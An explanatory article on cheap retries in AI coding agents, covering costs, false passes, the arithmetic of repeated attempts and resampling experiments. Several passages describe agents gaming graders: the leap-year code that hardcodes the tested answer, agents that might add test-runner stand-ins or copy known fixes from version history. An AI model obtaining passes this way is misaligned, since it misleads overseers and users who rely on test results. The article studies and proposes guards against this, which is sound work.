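# Cheap retries in AI agents: effects on strategy, grader exploitation and human review

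## What a retry is and what it costs

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to change software for a user. The user describes a task in ordinary language ("fix the failing tests"), and the agent opens files, edits them and runs commands until it stops and returns a result. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI both work this way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes Codex CLI as a software agent that runs on the user's own machine. Agents fail often enough that trying again is routine. Another attempt at a small task usually costs less than a dollar, and an automatic test can often show whether it worked, so no person has to look at the failures.

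An attempt is one complete try at a task, ending in a result that a test or other check can grade. A retry is another attempt after an earlier one failed.

### How an agent works through a task

The language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and feeds the output back to the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a cycle of gathering context, acting and verifying. For "fix the failing tests", it lists six steps: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Each output is added to the model's input, so an error message from the second step can affect the edit in the fifth. The cycle ends when the model marks the task as done, a person interrupts, or the harness reaches a limit on steps or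 spending.

A small bug in Tornado, a Python library for network programs, shows how this can go wrong and then right. It was one of 75 real bugs in Python projects that Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a small OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-mini, to repair in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*. Tornado runs its work through an "event loop", an object that waits for incoming data and calls the right code when the data arrives. A program can ask for a new loop to become the current one, but the bug made a test of that feature crash with the message "current IOLoop already exists".

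The agent received the public bug report and the output of the failing test. It could respond up to eight times, each time with a command to run, a request to run the test, or a declaration that it had finished. In one attempt, it declared that it had finished in its first response, without having changed anything. The harness ran the test again, got the same crash and recorded a failure. It then restored the files and started over with the same prompt. This time the agent repaired the code and the test passed.

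Nothing about the task had changed between the two attempts. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can lead to quite different series of actions, and a plain retry is a bet on that randomness. (Tornado was an easy case. Most plain retries in the experiment failed again.)

### Four practices that go by the same name

Much of what looks like retrying happens inside a single attempt. The agent edits, runs a test, reads the error and edits again before anything external grades the work. The agent starts these rounds itself, and some are wasted. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Claude Code attempt to fix a bug in the web framework Django, in which the agent ran the same test eight times without changing its fix and kept hitting the same module error. The attempt eventually passed, and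 the reruns made up about 3% of its cost.

A fresh attempt starts from the original task and carries nothing over. The surrounding software can launch one after a failed test, as in the Tornado case, or a user can open a new session. A new Claude Code session begins without the earlier conversation, but it loads a memory file where the tool saves lessons, and edited files stay on disk. It is therefore a fresh attempt only if someone restores the files and clears the memory file.

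Other retries carry a record of the failure: the full transcript, a lesson that the model writes about what went wrong, or an extract of the error messages. A user can start one by typing that the test still fails, and software can start one too. In Claude Code, for example, the user can give the /goal command a condition and a limit. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains that a second model checks the condition each time the agent tries to stop, and the agent goes back to work until the condition is met or the limit is reached. In its example, the user asks for a web page to reach a performance score of 90 and ends with "stop after 5 tries".

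In best-of-N, the user or the harness asks for N attempts without waiting for one to fail, and a grader keeps the one that scores highest. For incoming bug reports, Anthropic suggests prompting the agent to explore three solutions in separate copies of the project and have a judge review them. All three cost money, even when the first would have been good enough.

### Graders, false passes and exploits

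All of this depends on the grader, which is whatever automatically accepts, rejects or scores an attempt. The Tornado test and the second model behind /goal are both graders. A test suite checks only the cases someone thought to include, so it can produce a false pass, meaning an incorrect result that the grader accepts.

Suppose an agent has to write a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and the tests try only 2023 and 2024. One agent writes code that accepts every year divisible by four. This is a mistake, since 1900 was not a leap year, but the code happens to pass both tests. Another agent reads the tests and writes code that answers "yes" for 2024 and "no" for every other year, which also passes. The second agent's result is an exploit, a false pass that an agent obtains by targeting the grader instead of doing the task. The grader's output doesn't distinguish it from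 the first agent's accidental pass, because it shows two passed tests in both cases.

Hidden tests, which the agent cannot see, catch some of these results, but they do not separate honest mistakes from exploits. A hidden test on the year 2028 would reject the exploit and accept the honest mistake, while a hidden test on 1900 would do the reverse. Someone has to read the code or the trajectory (the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and the responses it received) to tell the two apart.

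Hiding the tests can separate models that otherwise score the same, as it did in *Benchmarking frontier models as coding agents*, a small comparison by the software vendor Latitude. When the models could run the tests, every model solved every task. With the tests hidden, they differed on one subtle bug, which the GPT-5.6 models solved every time, while no Claude model got past 5 of 13. The comparison illustrates the effect of hiding tests but doesn't support a ranking of the models, because the whole difference rests on one bug and, as Latitude discloses, a Claude model built and ran the comparison.

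False passes also occur in ordinary repair work. Ye and colleagues ran each project's full test suite on the retries that had passed the tests for the bug being repaired. Of 54 successful plain retries, 3 failed other tests that the project's own fix passes. Some tests in the suites check formatting or timing, so a failure doesn't always mean that the program misbehaves.

To guard against exploits, the researchers in the same experiment made the test files read-only. They also flagged any attempt that added configuration for the test runner or a module that could stand in for it, since either can produce a "pass" without a real test. They found no such attempt.

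Agents may also be able to look up the answers to benchmarks that draw on public projects, because the real fix is already online and may be in the project's version history. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports removing the history and blocking access to GitHub, and warns that more powerful models may find other ways to game the test. An agent that copied the real fix would submit correct code, so the result would not strictly be a false pass, but the agent would have passed without solving the problem itself.

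### What one attempt costs

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. Input tokens include the user's request, every file the agent has read and the output of every command. According to Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, output costs roughly five times as much as input because the model generates output tokens one at a time, which occupies the hardware for longer. In November 2026, Amplifying's *Coding Models Index* listed Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest current models, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

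The same index lists $0.20 per million tokens for "cache reads", which are text that the provider has already processed for an earlier request. A million tokens of new input would cost $8. The discount matters a lot for agents because the harness resends the growing conversation at every step.

Hu and colleagues measured the cost of whole attempts on two sets of real programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bug reports and requests from Python projects. SWE-bench Pro is harder, and the sample here over-represents its more expensive tasks. Each range covers three runs.

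| Agent and model | Verified: cost per attempt | Verified: solved | Pro: cost per attempt | Pro: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.52–0.60 | 74–75.5% | $0.88–0.92 | 52–56% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.61–0.67 | 71.5–74% | $0.98–1.07 | 49–55% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax-M3 | $0.44–0.48 | 71.5–78% | $0.85–0.90 | 56–64% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | $0.11–0.12 | 65–70.5% | $0.13 | 41–47% |

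Small bugs can cost even less to retry. A plain retry with the small model cost Ye and colleagues about two cents. Long tasks with the strongest models cost more. On Senior SWE-Bench, where the best models solve 34.7% of tasks in one attempt, Snorkel AI (2026) plots average costs on a scale that runs to $6 per task. The comparison page *Fable 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists higher costs from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long tasks by the company Datacurve. A run cost $8.39 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $21.63 with Claude Fable 5, and their pass rates were too close to tell which model did better.

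If an hour of a developer's work costs an employer $80 in wages and overheads, a 55-cent attempt costs as much as 25 seconds of the developer's time, a $1 attempt as much as 45 seconds, and the $21.63 run as much as about 16 minutes. At that rate, an employer could buy dozens of attempts at a small or medium task for the price of one hour of a developer's time, but only three or four attempts at one of the longest tasks. The true hourly cost varies widely by country and seniority.

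### From cheap attempts to large bills

Retries can be expensive in total even when each one is cheap. Hu and colleagues calculated that running every combination in their study three times would take 96 runs of 100 or 200 tasks each and cost about $7,500, or roughly 52 cents per attempt. Because of the total cost, they repeated only some of the combinations.

Companies face the same multiplication on a larger scale, and Uber is the best documented case of 2026. To encourage staff to use AI coding tools, Uber had ranked teams by total usage on an internal leaderboard. *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) cites reports that the year's budget for those tools was gone by spring. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said he could not yet link the spending to more useful features for customers.

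*Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) reported that by August, Uber's weekly agent requests had grown 9.4-fold since February, while its total AI spending had been stable since April. The company sent smaller tasks to cheaper models, capped interactive sessions at 400,000 tokens and kept cached text for an hour instead of five minutes. Uber estimated that, with the model held constant, its cost per session was 52% below the June peak.

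Uber calculates its total cost as the product of six terms: users, sessions per user, turns per session, requests per turn, tokens per request and price per token. Retries can increase several of these terms. A fresh attempt may add a session, a complaint from the user adds a turn, and another round of edits adds requests. No term separates retries from other work, so the Uber case documents the overall cost of coding agents but not the share spent on retries.

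Anthropic reports that its business customers spend an average of about $13 per developer per active day and $150–250 a month, with 90% of users below $30 a day. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that some heavy users have run up monthly bills above $150,000. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reports that the consultancy set a monthly limit of $29 per employee in October, after some had been spending as much as $1,000. At 55 cents each, $29 buys about 50 attempts a month, so the cap gives employees a reason to ration retries.

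### Three claims about cheap retries

The first claim about strategy is that cheap retries favour trial and error over understanding. An agent does not pay for its own attempts and may have no information about prices, so price would affect its strategy mainly through the people who train models, build harnesses and set limits. The most direct test would hold the model and the tasks fixed, change the price or the number of attempts, and record whether the agent reads and diagnoses less before it edits. If agents investigate just as much when attempts are nearly free, the claim is wrong. Comparisons at equal cost are also relevant, because guessing is a reasonable way to spend the money if fresh attempts solve at least as many tasks per dollar as careful diagnosis, but a low price alone is otherwise a poor reason to guess.

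The exploitation claim is that repeated attempts raise the chance of passing a test without doing the task. The claim would be stronger if more tasks ended in a false pass when agents were allowed more attempts against the same grader, and weaker if the number stayed flat. Even if the number clearly rose, the additional false passes could all be accidental. To show that failure makes agents more likely to seek exploits, researchers would need trajectories in which agents target the grader more often after failing than at the start.

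The last claim is that cheap retries shift the work of checking onto people. A full minute of a developer's time spent checking the result of a 55-cent attempt costs more than the attempt itself. Retries could add to this review burden by letting through more results that are plausible but wrong. They could also reduce it, since a good grader discards failures before anyone reads them. To find out which happens, researchers would need to measure human time per correct change with and without retries. Most field data describe something broader, such as the growth in code awaiting review at firms where agents write more code of every kind. That queue could grow because of the volume of code alone, even if agents never retried.

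## The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attempt can end in a correct result, a false pass or a failure. Write p for the chance of a correct result and q for the chance of a false pass, whether accidental or deliberate. The chance of failure is then 1 − p − q. (This assumes that the grader accepts every correct result. If it rejects some, p stands for the chance of a correct result that also passes.)

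The values of p and q are enough to calculate how many false passes retries produce if the agent behaves the same way on every attempt. That number is a baseline for the exploitation claim, since only a higher number suggests that failure changes an agent's behaviour.

### Chances over k attempts

Suppose an agent makes k fresh attempts at one task and the outcome of one attempt has no influence on the next. Each attempt misses a correct result with probability 1 − p, so all k miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one correct attempt is therefore

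1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The average of this over a set of tasks is coverage, or pass@k. The same reasoning gives the chance of at least one false pass:

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

The chance of at least one correct result and the chance of at least one false pass both approach certainty as the number of attempts, k, grows. If each attempt has a 1% chance of a correct result and a 2% chance of a false pass, 50 independent attempts have a 39.5% chance of producing at least one correct result and a 63.6% chance of producing at least one false pass. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, gives the formula for coverage, the chance of at least one correct result in k attempts. It also states that coverage often rises more slowly in practice, because attempts are correlated and graders are imperfect.

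These formulas apply when all k attempts run. Software that retries after a failed test usually stops at the first pass, which changes the risk a great deal. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.01, a full batch of 50 attempts would contain a false pass 39.5% of the time, but an agent that stops at the first pass almost always finishes with a correct solution long before the 50th attempt.

### Stopping at the first pass

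To finish with a correct result on attempt j, the agent has to fail j − 1 times and then get it right. The chance of that is (1 − p − q)ʲ⁻¹ × p. Adding up these chances for attempts 1 to k gives

chance of accepting a correct result = p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᵏ]

chance of accepting a false pass = q/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᵏ].

The part in square brackets is the chance that anything passes within k attempts. Dividing by it gives the probability that an accepted result is correct, p/(p + q), which does not depend on k. On a single task, extra attempts therefore make the agent more likely to submit something, but they do not change the probability that what it submits is correct. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.01, an accepted result is correct 98% of the time. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.02, it is correct one time in three, whether it passed on the first attempt or the fiftieth.

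Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same formula for a harness that runs every attempt and then picks at random among those that passed. In best-of-N with a scoring model, the harness instead picks the attempt with the top score. Iyengar also shows that accuracy then depends on how often the very highest-scoring results are correct, which can be higher or lower than the average among results that pass.

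### Why false passes pile up across many tasks

The constant ratio holds for one task. Across a mixed set of tasks, false passes do become a larger share of what the grader accepts. An invented example shows how. An agent has 100 tasks:

- 60 easy tasks, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.01
- 40 hard tasks, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.02

With one attempt each, the agent solves 60 × 0.5 = 30 easy tasks and 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 hard tasks, for a total of 30.4. It also produces 60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.02 = 1.4 false passes, so about 4% of the accepted results are wrong.

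If the agent can make up to 50 attempts at each task and stops at the first pass, practically all 60 easy tasks pass, because each attempt has a 0.51 probability of passing, correctly or falsely. Of these, 60 × 0.5/0.51 = 58.8 are correct and 1.2 are false. Each attempt at a hard task passes with probability 0.03, so 1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 78.2% of the hard tasks, or 31.3, pass within 50 attempts. One third of them, 10.4, are correct and 20.9 are false. In total, there are 69.2 correct results and 22.0 false passes, so 24% of the accepted results are wrong.

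| Attempts allowed per task | Correct | False passes | False share of accepted results | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4 | 1.4 | 4% | 68.2 |
| 5 | 59.0 | 4.9 | 8% | 36.0 |
| 10 | 62.3 | 8.2 | 12% | 29.5 |
| 50 | 69.2 | 22.0 | 24% | 8.7 |
| No limit | 72.2 | 27.8 | 28% | 0 |

Later passes are more often false because the mix of open tasks changes, even though the agent and grader perform as well as before. Easy tasks pass early and leave the pool, so late passes come almost entirely from hard tasks, where two passes in three are false. Raising the limit from 10 to 50 attempts adds 7.0 correct results and 13.9 false passes.

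When a task's difficulty is unknown, each failure is evidence that the task is hard. Before the first attempt, a random task has a 60% chance of being easy. That chance falls to 43% after one failure, 16% after three, and under 5% after five. A pass on the sixth attempt therefore deserves much less trust than a pass on the first, even though the grader scores them the same.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, set out a model of this kind. They took its values from the results of a small open language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct solution per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests reject three quarters of wrong solutions. One rejected attempt therefore lowers the chance that a task is easy from 58% to 17%. Rao,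 Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, prove a similar result for answers to mathematics problems. They also had human experts check accepted answers, and 28% were false where a pass appeared within two attempts, compared with 49% where it took five to eight.

### How much harm a false pass can do before retries stop paying

Whether 69.2 correct results and 22.0 false passes are better than 30.4 and 1.4 depends on how much harm a false pass does. Let h be the harm of one false pass divided by the benefit of one correct result. If a correct patch saves a developer an hour and a hidden bug takes two hours to find and repair, h is 2.

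One attempt per task is worth 30.4 − 1.4h. Up to fifty are worth 69.2 − 22.0h. One attempt is better when

30.4 − 1.4h > 69.2 − 22.0h, or 20.6h > 38.8,

which means when h is above about 1.9. This holds even if computing is free.

At a harm of h = 2, an employer does better to allow a few retries than to forbid them. One attempt is worth 27.6, five are worth 49.2, and fifty are worth 25.2. Most of the easy tasks need only a few attempts, and the damage comes from the many attempts after those.

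The best limit on attempts depends on the expected gain from one more, which for a single task is p − hq. This is positive as long as h is below p/q, which is 50 for the easy tasks in the example and 0.5 for the hard ones. A harness that can't distinguish them has to set the limit by the mix of tasks still open. After five rounds, about 1.7 easy tasks and 34.3 hard tasks remain. With h = 2, a sixth round would gain 0.8 on the easy tasks and lose 1.0 on the hard ones, so the best limit is five. With h = 1, it is seven. A single attempt is best when h is between about 14 and 22, and above that the agent shouldn't be used at all. If h is below 0.5, another attempt always has a positive expected gain, so there is no best limit.

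The price of computing barely matters here. If each attempt costs 55 cents, as in the Claude Code figures for SWE-bench Verified, and each correct result is worth $55, the best limit with h = 2 is still five. Stroebl and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own model. When computing is free in it, the best number of attempts is three or fewer if a false pass does 0.7, 1 or 2 times as much harm as a correct result does good, and zero if it does ten times as much.

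### Pandora's box and the price of a try

So far the agent could only try again, but a developer with a broken program can also stop guessing and find out what is wrong. Economists' standard model for this kind of choice comes from *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979). A searcher, Pandora, faces a row of closed boxes, each holding a prize. She knows the odds for each prize but not its size. She pays a fee for each box she opens, and she can stop at any time and keep the best prize she has found.

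Weitzman gives each box a "reservation price" z, the size of a sure prize that would make Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box. At this value, the fee for opening the box equals the expected amount by which its prize exceeds z. The best policy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once the best prize so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

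Suppose a box holds a prize R with probability p and is otherwise empty, and opening it costs c. Then p(R − z) = c, so

z = R − c/p.

If Pandora has nothing yet, the box is worth opening when z is positive, which means pR is more than c. If all the boxes hold the same prize, she should open them in order of their chance of success per dollar, from highest to lowest.

A fresh attempt at a coding task is a box of this kind, and an agent that can retry without limit has an unlimited supply of identical ones. If the task is worth $55 and an attempt costs 55 cents, it is rational to try whenever the chance of success is above 1%. If an attempt costs $21.63, the price of a long benchmark run with Claude Fable 5, the chance has to be above about 39%. A low price therefore justifies attempts that are unlikely to succeed, which is the simplest rational case for trial and error.

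False passes change the condition from pR > c to (p − hq)R > c. On the hard tasks in the example, with h = 2, the left side is negative, so the condition fails even when c is zero.

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, used Weitzman's rule to decide how many answers to draw from a language model. Since nobody knows the odds in advance, their method estimates the reservation price from the scores seen so far. It matched the scores of best-of-N with 15–35% fewer answers. The scores came from a reward model, which rates answers, so the result shows a saving in the number of answers needed to reach a given score. It doesn't show how often those answers fooled the grader.

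### Trying at once or investigating first

In Weitzman's model, a searcher must pay a fee to open a box before taking its contents. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) also lets the searcher take a box unopened, which saves the fee but risks getting less than expected. An agent has the same choice when it can either apply a likely fix immediately or spend effort checking the diagnosis first. Doval finds the best policy only under certain conditions. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) shows that the better of two simple policies, following Weitzman's rule or taking the most promising box unopened, earns at least half of the best possible payoff.

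When a failed fix does no damage and the agent can try again, the comparison is easier. Let an attempt cost c and an investigation cost d, and suppose that the investigation raises the chance of success per attempt from p₀ to p₁. Leave out false passes for the moment. An agent that keeps making fresh attempts needs 1/p of them on average, so guessing costs c/p₀ and investigating first costs d + c/p₁. Investigating is cheaper when

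d < c × (1/p₀ − 1/p₁).

Suppose a bug has ten equally likely possible causes, each with its own fix, and an investigation would identify the right one for certain. An agent that guesses without remembering which fixes have failed needs ten attempts on average. The investigation reduces that to one, so it's worth up to nine attempts. At 55 cents each, that's $4.95, or less than four minutes of a developer's time at $80 an hour. If a developer would need half an hour to find the cause, it's rational to let the agent guess. If the agent can find the cause itself by reading a dollar's worth of code, it should do that instead. An agent that remembers which fixes have failed needs only 5.5 attempts on average, so the investigation is worth no more than $2.48.

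The agent's initial chance of success matters as much as the prices. If an investigation would raise that chance from 50% to 90%, it would save less than one attempt on average. If it would raise the chance from 1% to 20%, it would save an average of 95 attempts, worth about $52.

Only the ratio of d to c matters, which complicates the claim that cheap retries favour trial and error. When an agent does its own investigating, d and c are both token costs, so a fall in token prices lowers them together and leaves the ratio unchanged. Cheaper tokens favour guessing over diagnosis by people, whose time has not become cheaper, but give an agent no reason to read less code before it edits.

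An agent can use its failures to decide when to switch from guessing to diagnosis. At the start, it may not know whether a task is easy or hard, and a quick attempt helps it find out. After five failures in the 100-task example, the task is almost certainly hard, and an investigation that helps on hard tasks is then a much better use of effort than a sixth guess. A policy of making a few quick attempts before diagnosing can therefore beat both pure guessing and diagnosing every task.

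The same evidence can guide the choice between tasks. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proves that, among policies made up of independent attempts, it is best to give every unsolved task one attempt per round. On a set of real GitHub issues, this policy needed 17–36 times fewer attempts to reach the same coverage as retrying each task until it was solved. The latter is a weak baseline, since it can use every available attempt on a single impossible task. The proof also covers imperfect graders, but its objective counts only correct results, with no penalty for false passes.

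### When trial and error is the right policy

Guessing makes most sense when an attempt takes few resources compared with gathering information, the chance of success isn't tiny, failures do no lasting damage and the grader almost never accepts a wrong result. A proof checker is close to an ideal grader because it accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. When q is zero, every accepted result is correct, so only the resources used by the attempts matter. If attempts used no resources and time didn't matter, it would be irrational to spend anything on understanding a task the agent could eventually solve by guessing.

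That conclusion fails when the grader makes mistakes. For a hard task from the example, with h = 2 and free attempts, guessing until something passes yields a correct result one time in three and a false pass two times in three. The average value is 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = −1, so it would be better to leave the task alone. Suppose an investigation raises p from 0.01 to 0.2 and leaves q at 0.02. An accepted result is then correct 91% of the time, and the average value is 0.73. Even though attempts are free, the investigation is worth doing if it costs less than 73% of the value of a correct result, because it raises the ratio of p to q, which retries don't change.

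An agent also has more reason to check before acting when it cannot undo a mistake. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) describes a version of the Pandora's box problem in which exactly one box holds a prize and the agent can commit only once. The agent can check boxes before committing, but each check multiplies the final reward by a factor γ below 1. With two boxes, it should commit immediately if the likelier box has a probability above γ of holding the prize, and check otherwise. If a check reduces the reward by 10%, for example, the agent should commit without checking only when it is more than 90% sure.

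Their coding task has the same structure. An agent must read a data file without knowing which character separates the columns, which quotation marks the file uses or whether to skip a header line. It can test one of these features at a time, or just run its code and see what happens. File names give hints about the format. Whether testing is worthwhile depends on how reliable the hints are and on the prices of a test and a run. (Whether agents act on such prices without help is an empirical matter, and Ding and colleagues found that they often don't.)

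### Do the assumptions hold?

Repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result, and the simple formula can greatly overestimate success if it ignores this. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from MATH, a set of competition math problems, in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

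Coding agents show the same pattern. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent made eight runs at each of 128 tasks. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10 and solved the other 35 in some runs. Its overall success rate was 19.5%. If every task had had that chance of being solved in each run, only about 23 would have gone unsolved in all eight. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly outcomes cluster by task in 147,002 recorded attempts by four combinations of model and agent software. They found values between 0.71 and 0.82 on a scale where 1 means that all attempts at a task end the same way.

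Most of this is difficulty, which the split into easy and hard tasks already roughly captures. The formulas require only that attempts at the same task be independent. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) compared five runs per coding problem and found no sign that one run's result affected the next: runs with neighbouring numbers agreed slightly less often than runs with distant ones (49.7% against 51.9%). This is a limited check, because the run numbers were only labels within a batch and may not reflect the order in which the runs took place.

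Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of using a second one. When Iyengar combined two models on MATH, the gain was 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points that independent failures would have implied. AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers to another set of mathematics problems were marked correct by at least six of eight judges, so asking another judge often repeats the mistake.

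**Nobody knows p and q in advance.** A small q is particularly hard to measure. If a developer carefully checks 100 attempts and finds no false pass, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which is more than the 2% that caused the problem in the example. The check also has to include hard tasks, because the late passes come from them. The developer has to repeat it when the model changes, because Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong answers pass fixed tests more often.

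Estimates can still be good enough to act on. Iyengar's planning method uses a sample of attempts whose correctness is known to estimate how difficulty and grader errors vary, then allocates a fixed budget based on those estimates. On new tasks, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. The tasks came from benchmarks with known answers, which a firm would have to pay people to produce for its own code.

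Weitzman warned that his rule depends on independent boxes and known odds, and that learning during the search could make the best policy very complicated. Later work recovers part of the rule when those conditions don't hold. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, shows that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of learning rules, and *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) recalculates them after each box is opened. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) uses a related index to tell an agent when to continue, start over or stop. To use this index, the agent has to forecast the cost of another attempt and the chance that it will improve on the best result so far.

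**An agent that learns from failure changes both p and q.** An error message can lead it to the real fault, which raises p, or to a change that merely satisfies the test, which raises q. On a hard task from the example, raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 would increase the chance that an accepted result is correct from 33% to 83%. Raising q from 0.02 to 0.1 instead would reduce that chance from 33% to 9%. In both cases the agent would pass much sooner, so anyone who watched only the pass rate would see an improvement.

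Srinivasan and colleagues cite a case in which carrying work over raised the pass rate. The system, FailFast–RestartSmart, passed 71.8% of its tasks when replacement attempts kept the code edits from abandoned attempts, and 66.8% when they started from nothing. Both figures include any solution the benchmark's tests accept, correct or not, so they measure p + q and don't show how much of the gain was correct work.

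## Experiments on resampling against imperfect graders

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave language models up to 10,000 fresh attempts at the same problem. The title refers to the idea that monkeys typing at random would eventually produce a masterpiece.

Coverage kept growing with the number of attempts. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the problems in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks, with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real GitHub issues, an agent running DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt.

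Retries also looked cost-effective. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the same agent software, solved 26.7% for $51.

These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so reaching them in practice requires a way to pick out the correct attempt. On the MATH problems, Brown and colleagues selected one answer per problem by taking the most common one or by using a reward model, and neither approach could reliably find the correct answer. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest gain from any selection method was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

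For software, tests can select among the attempts, and Brown and colleagues treat growth in coverage as growth in performance. With few attempts, this is nearly right even if the tests make mistakes. Iyengar proves that the loss over N attempts, compared with using a grader that never accepts a wrong result, is at most N times the average chance that the grader accepts one. If that chance is 1%, five attempts lose at most 5 percentage points. For 250 attempts the bound is 250 points, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 100.

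### Two faults in the tests

Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 34 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite were flaky, meaning that they could pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. Two of the issues involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. Some of the agent's solutions left the items in whatever order Python produced, so they passed on some runs and failed on others.

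Retries make this kind of lucky pass more likely. If a flaky test lets a wrong solution through one time in ten, 20 wrong attempts have an 88% chance of at least one pass. In this experiment the effect on the total was small, and the results looked similar without the affected issues.

In CodeContests, at least one of the correct solutions supplied with the dataset failed the tests for 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but their tests accept only one. Other tests use automatically generated inputs that break the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description specifies a positive number. An agent then has to keep trying until it happens to produce the expected output. Rejecting correct solutions also raises the share of false passes among accepted results, because wrong solutions still pass as often as before.

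### Weak tests and weak models

Brown and colleagues used the same tests to choose solutions and to grade the final result, so a wrong solution that passed counted as a success. Stroebl and colleagues used different tests for the two steps. They accepted or rejected each attempt using the original tests in HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of Python problems, both of which have only a few tests per problem. They then graded the solutions that passed using hidden tests from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests per problem.

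The researchers generated at least 200 attempts per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem. GPT-4o was the strongest model they tested. The others included Llama 3.1, Code Llama, Cohere's Command models and smaller ones such as Mistral 7B and CodeGen.

The less accurate a model was on single attempts, the larger the share of its accepted solutions that were wrong. This limits what a weak model can achieve by retrying. Suppose 85% of its accepted solutions are correct, while a strong model gets 90% right on the first try. The weak model can't catch up however many attempts it makes, because extra attempts don't improve the 85%. Several models in the experiment were in this position relative to GPT-4o. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses the same ceiling to measure the most a grader could add.

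One of the false passes came from CodeGen. The task was to return the positive numbers in a list, but the function also cut off their decimals, so 2.5 became 2. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Stroebl and colleagues read ten false passes closely and found logical errors like this one, unhandled edge cases and code that was too slow for large inputs.

These false passes look like accidents. The attempts were independent, and no model received information about an earlier failure, so the experiment can't show whether failure leads an agent to look for exploits. It does show that false passes accumulate from ordinary mistakes alone.

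To find the best limit on the number of attempts, the researchers replayed their recorded solutions in 1,000 random orders, stopping each time at the first one that passed. A correct solution earned one point, a false pass incurred a penalty, and a run with no pass scored zero. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though they treated computing as free.

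The limit depends heavily on the model and the tests. As attempts increased, the false-pass rate rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama and the Command models, so many more attempts were worthwhile for those models when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference, but they found that most of the gap between strong and weak models came from problems with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, less than 90% of the accepted solutions were correct. Improving the tests for those problems would therefore help more than strictly limiting attempts on every problem.

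False passes were also less readable than correct solutions. They more often violated instructions about naming, line length and comments, which might give a reviewer a small hint that something is wrong.

### Newer models

HumanEval has become too easy for this kind of experiment. When Meir and colleagues ran it with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, the model solved almost every problem within a few rounds. It made so few mistakes that there were few wrong solutions for weak tests to accept.

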